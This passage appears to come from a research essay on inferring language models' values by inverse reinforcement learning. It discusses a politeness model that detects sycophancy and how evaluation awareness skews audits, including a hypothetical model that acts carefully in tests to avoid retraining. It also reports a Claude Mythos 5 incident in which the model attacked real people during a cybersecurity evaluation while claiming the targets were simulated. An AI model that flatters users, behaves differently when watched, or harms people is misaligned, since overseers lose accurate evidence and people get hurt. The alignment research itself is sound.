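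If the researchers have both sets of weights, they can also calculate the log-ratio $\log(\pi_E/\pi_B)$ directly. If it doesn't match $R^*$, training failed to express the objective in the model's behaviour. If it does match but $\hat R$ doesn't, the mismatch arose when inferring the reward.

### Fitting a theory of polite speech

Another approach starts from a psychological theory of what a speaker might want. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model that psychologists had developed to explain white lies and tactful hints. A typical scenario describes someone who has baked a cake and a speaker who privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The theory gives an option $u$, for a true rating $s$,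 the probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}]\big).$$

The three utilities measure how well the words convey the true rating, how good they make the listener feel, and how well they present the speaker as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. A further number, $\phi$, is the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure informativeness). Bayesian inference estimates these numbers from the language model's choices.

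This is IRL with three named features and an explicit account of how a speaker plans. The multiple-choice format also reduces a problem with using likelihood as a reward, which is that a phrase can score higher just because it is common in English. The model answers with a letter, and the researchers shuffle the options, so phrase frequency affects its choice less.

Among commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, those given a small reasoning budget had a $\phi$ about 0.23 higher than those with none, so they projected more concern for information. During further training of two open models, the estimated weights changed most in the first quarter. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or training algorithm.

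Murthy and colleagues also gave models explicit goals in the prompt, which is closer to a planted-objective control than anything in the toxicity studies. Telling a model to be informative raised its weight on information. Telling it to make someone feel good lowered that weight and $\phi$, while the weight on self-presentation rose most clearly. The researchers interpret this combination as a sign of sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. They had not yet tested this interpretation on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

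The weights are easy to interpret because the theory allows only three reasons for choosing words. If a model chose its words for a fourth reason, the method would still fit three weights. As with PARED's eight features, the analyst can't find anything that isn't on the list. On held-out choices, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. The theory is therefore informative about these choices, but a simpler theory might predict them equally well.

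### When the model suspects a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as in normal use. The small models in the toxicity experiments probably couldn't tell the two apart, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

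The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same way regardless). Anthropic had used interpretability tools to look for awareness that influenced a concrete choice, and found it in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger complains that this figure doesn't measure how the choices changed or by how much.

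IRL is sensitive to how much a model changes its behavior when it suspects a test. Suppose a model gives a careful answer instead of a careless one 99% of the time when it suspects a test, and 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of audit prompts, it will give the careful answer in about 97% of them. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that finds both answers equally likely, the auditor infers that the careful answer has a reward 3.6 points higher. Outputs from ordinary use would imply a gap of only 0.4. Collecting more audit outputs would make the auditor more confident in the 3.6-point estimate.

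The model might have the same goal in tests and in ordinary use. If it aims to avoid being retrained, careful answers serve that goal during a test and matter less in ordinary use. An analyst who ignores the model's beliefs about whether it is being tested will conclude that it values care for its own sake. One remedy is to collect prompts and responses from ordinary use and run the base model on the same prompts for comparison, though users' privacy limits how much of this an outside auditor can do.

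When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour deserves more weight than its good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

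### Predicting outputs and representing a goal

An inferred reward that passes all these checks and accurately predicts which outputs a model prefers might still not correspond to anything the model uses. Every language model is optimal for some reward, so finding one that fits is no evidence that the model pursues a goal.

Two models could avoid insulting anyone during an audit for different reasons. One estimates how hurtful each possible continuation would be and avoids the worst. The other has only learned to give a few hundred words a very low probability. Inverse reinforcement learning could recover the same reward $\hat R$ from their outputs, but the models would behave differently if asked to write a cruel message in polite words, or in a language that their training didn't cover.

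The toxicity studies don't distinguish these cases. Joselowitz and colleagues computed $\hat R$ from the base model's internal states, and Patel and colleagues computed theirs from the embeddings of a separate small network. Neither reward was read from the internals of the model under investigation. Finding toxicity represented there wouldn't be enough either, because a model needs some representation of insults just to predict text that contains them. A linear layer on the base model's states could already detect toxic comments before that model had been trained against them.

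Evidence that a model represents a goal would have to come from intervening on its internals. An experimenter could look for an internal quantity that tracks the expected reward of a response before the model writes it, then change that quantity and see whether the model's choices shift as $\hat R$ predicts. If the same intervention also worked on unfamiliar tasks, where the model had to find new ways to reach the same result, learned word habits would be a poor explanation for the model's behavior.
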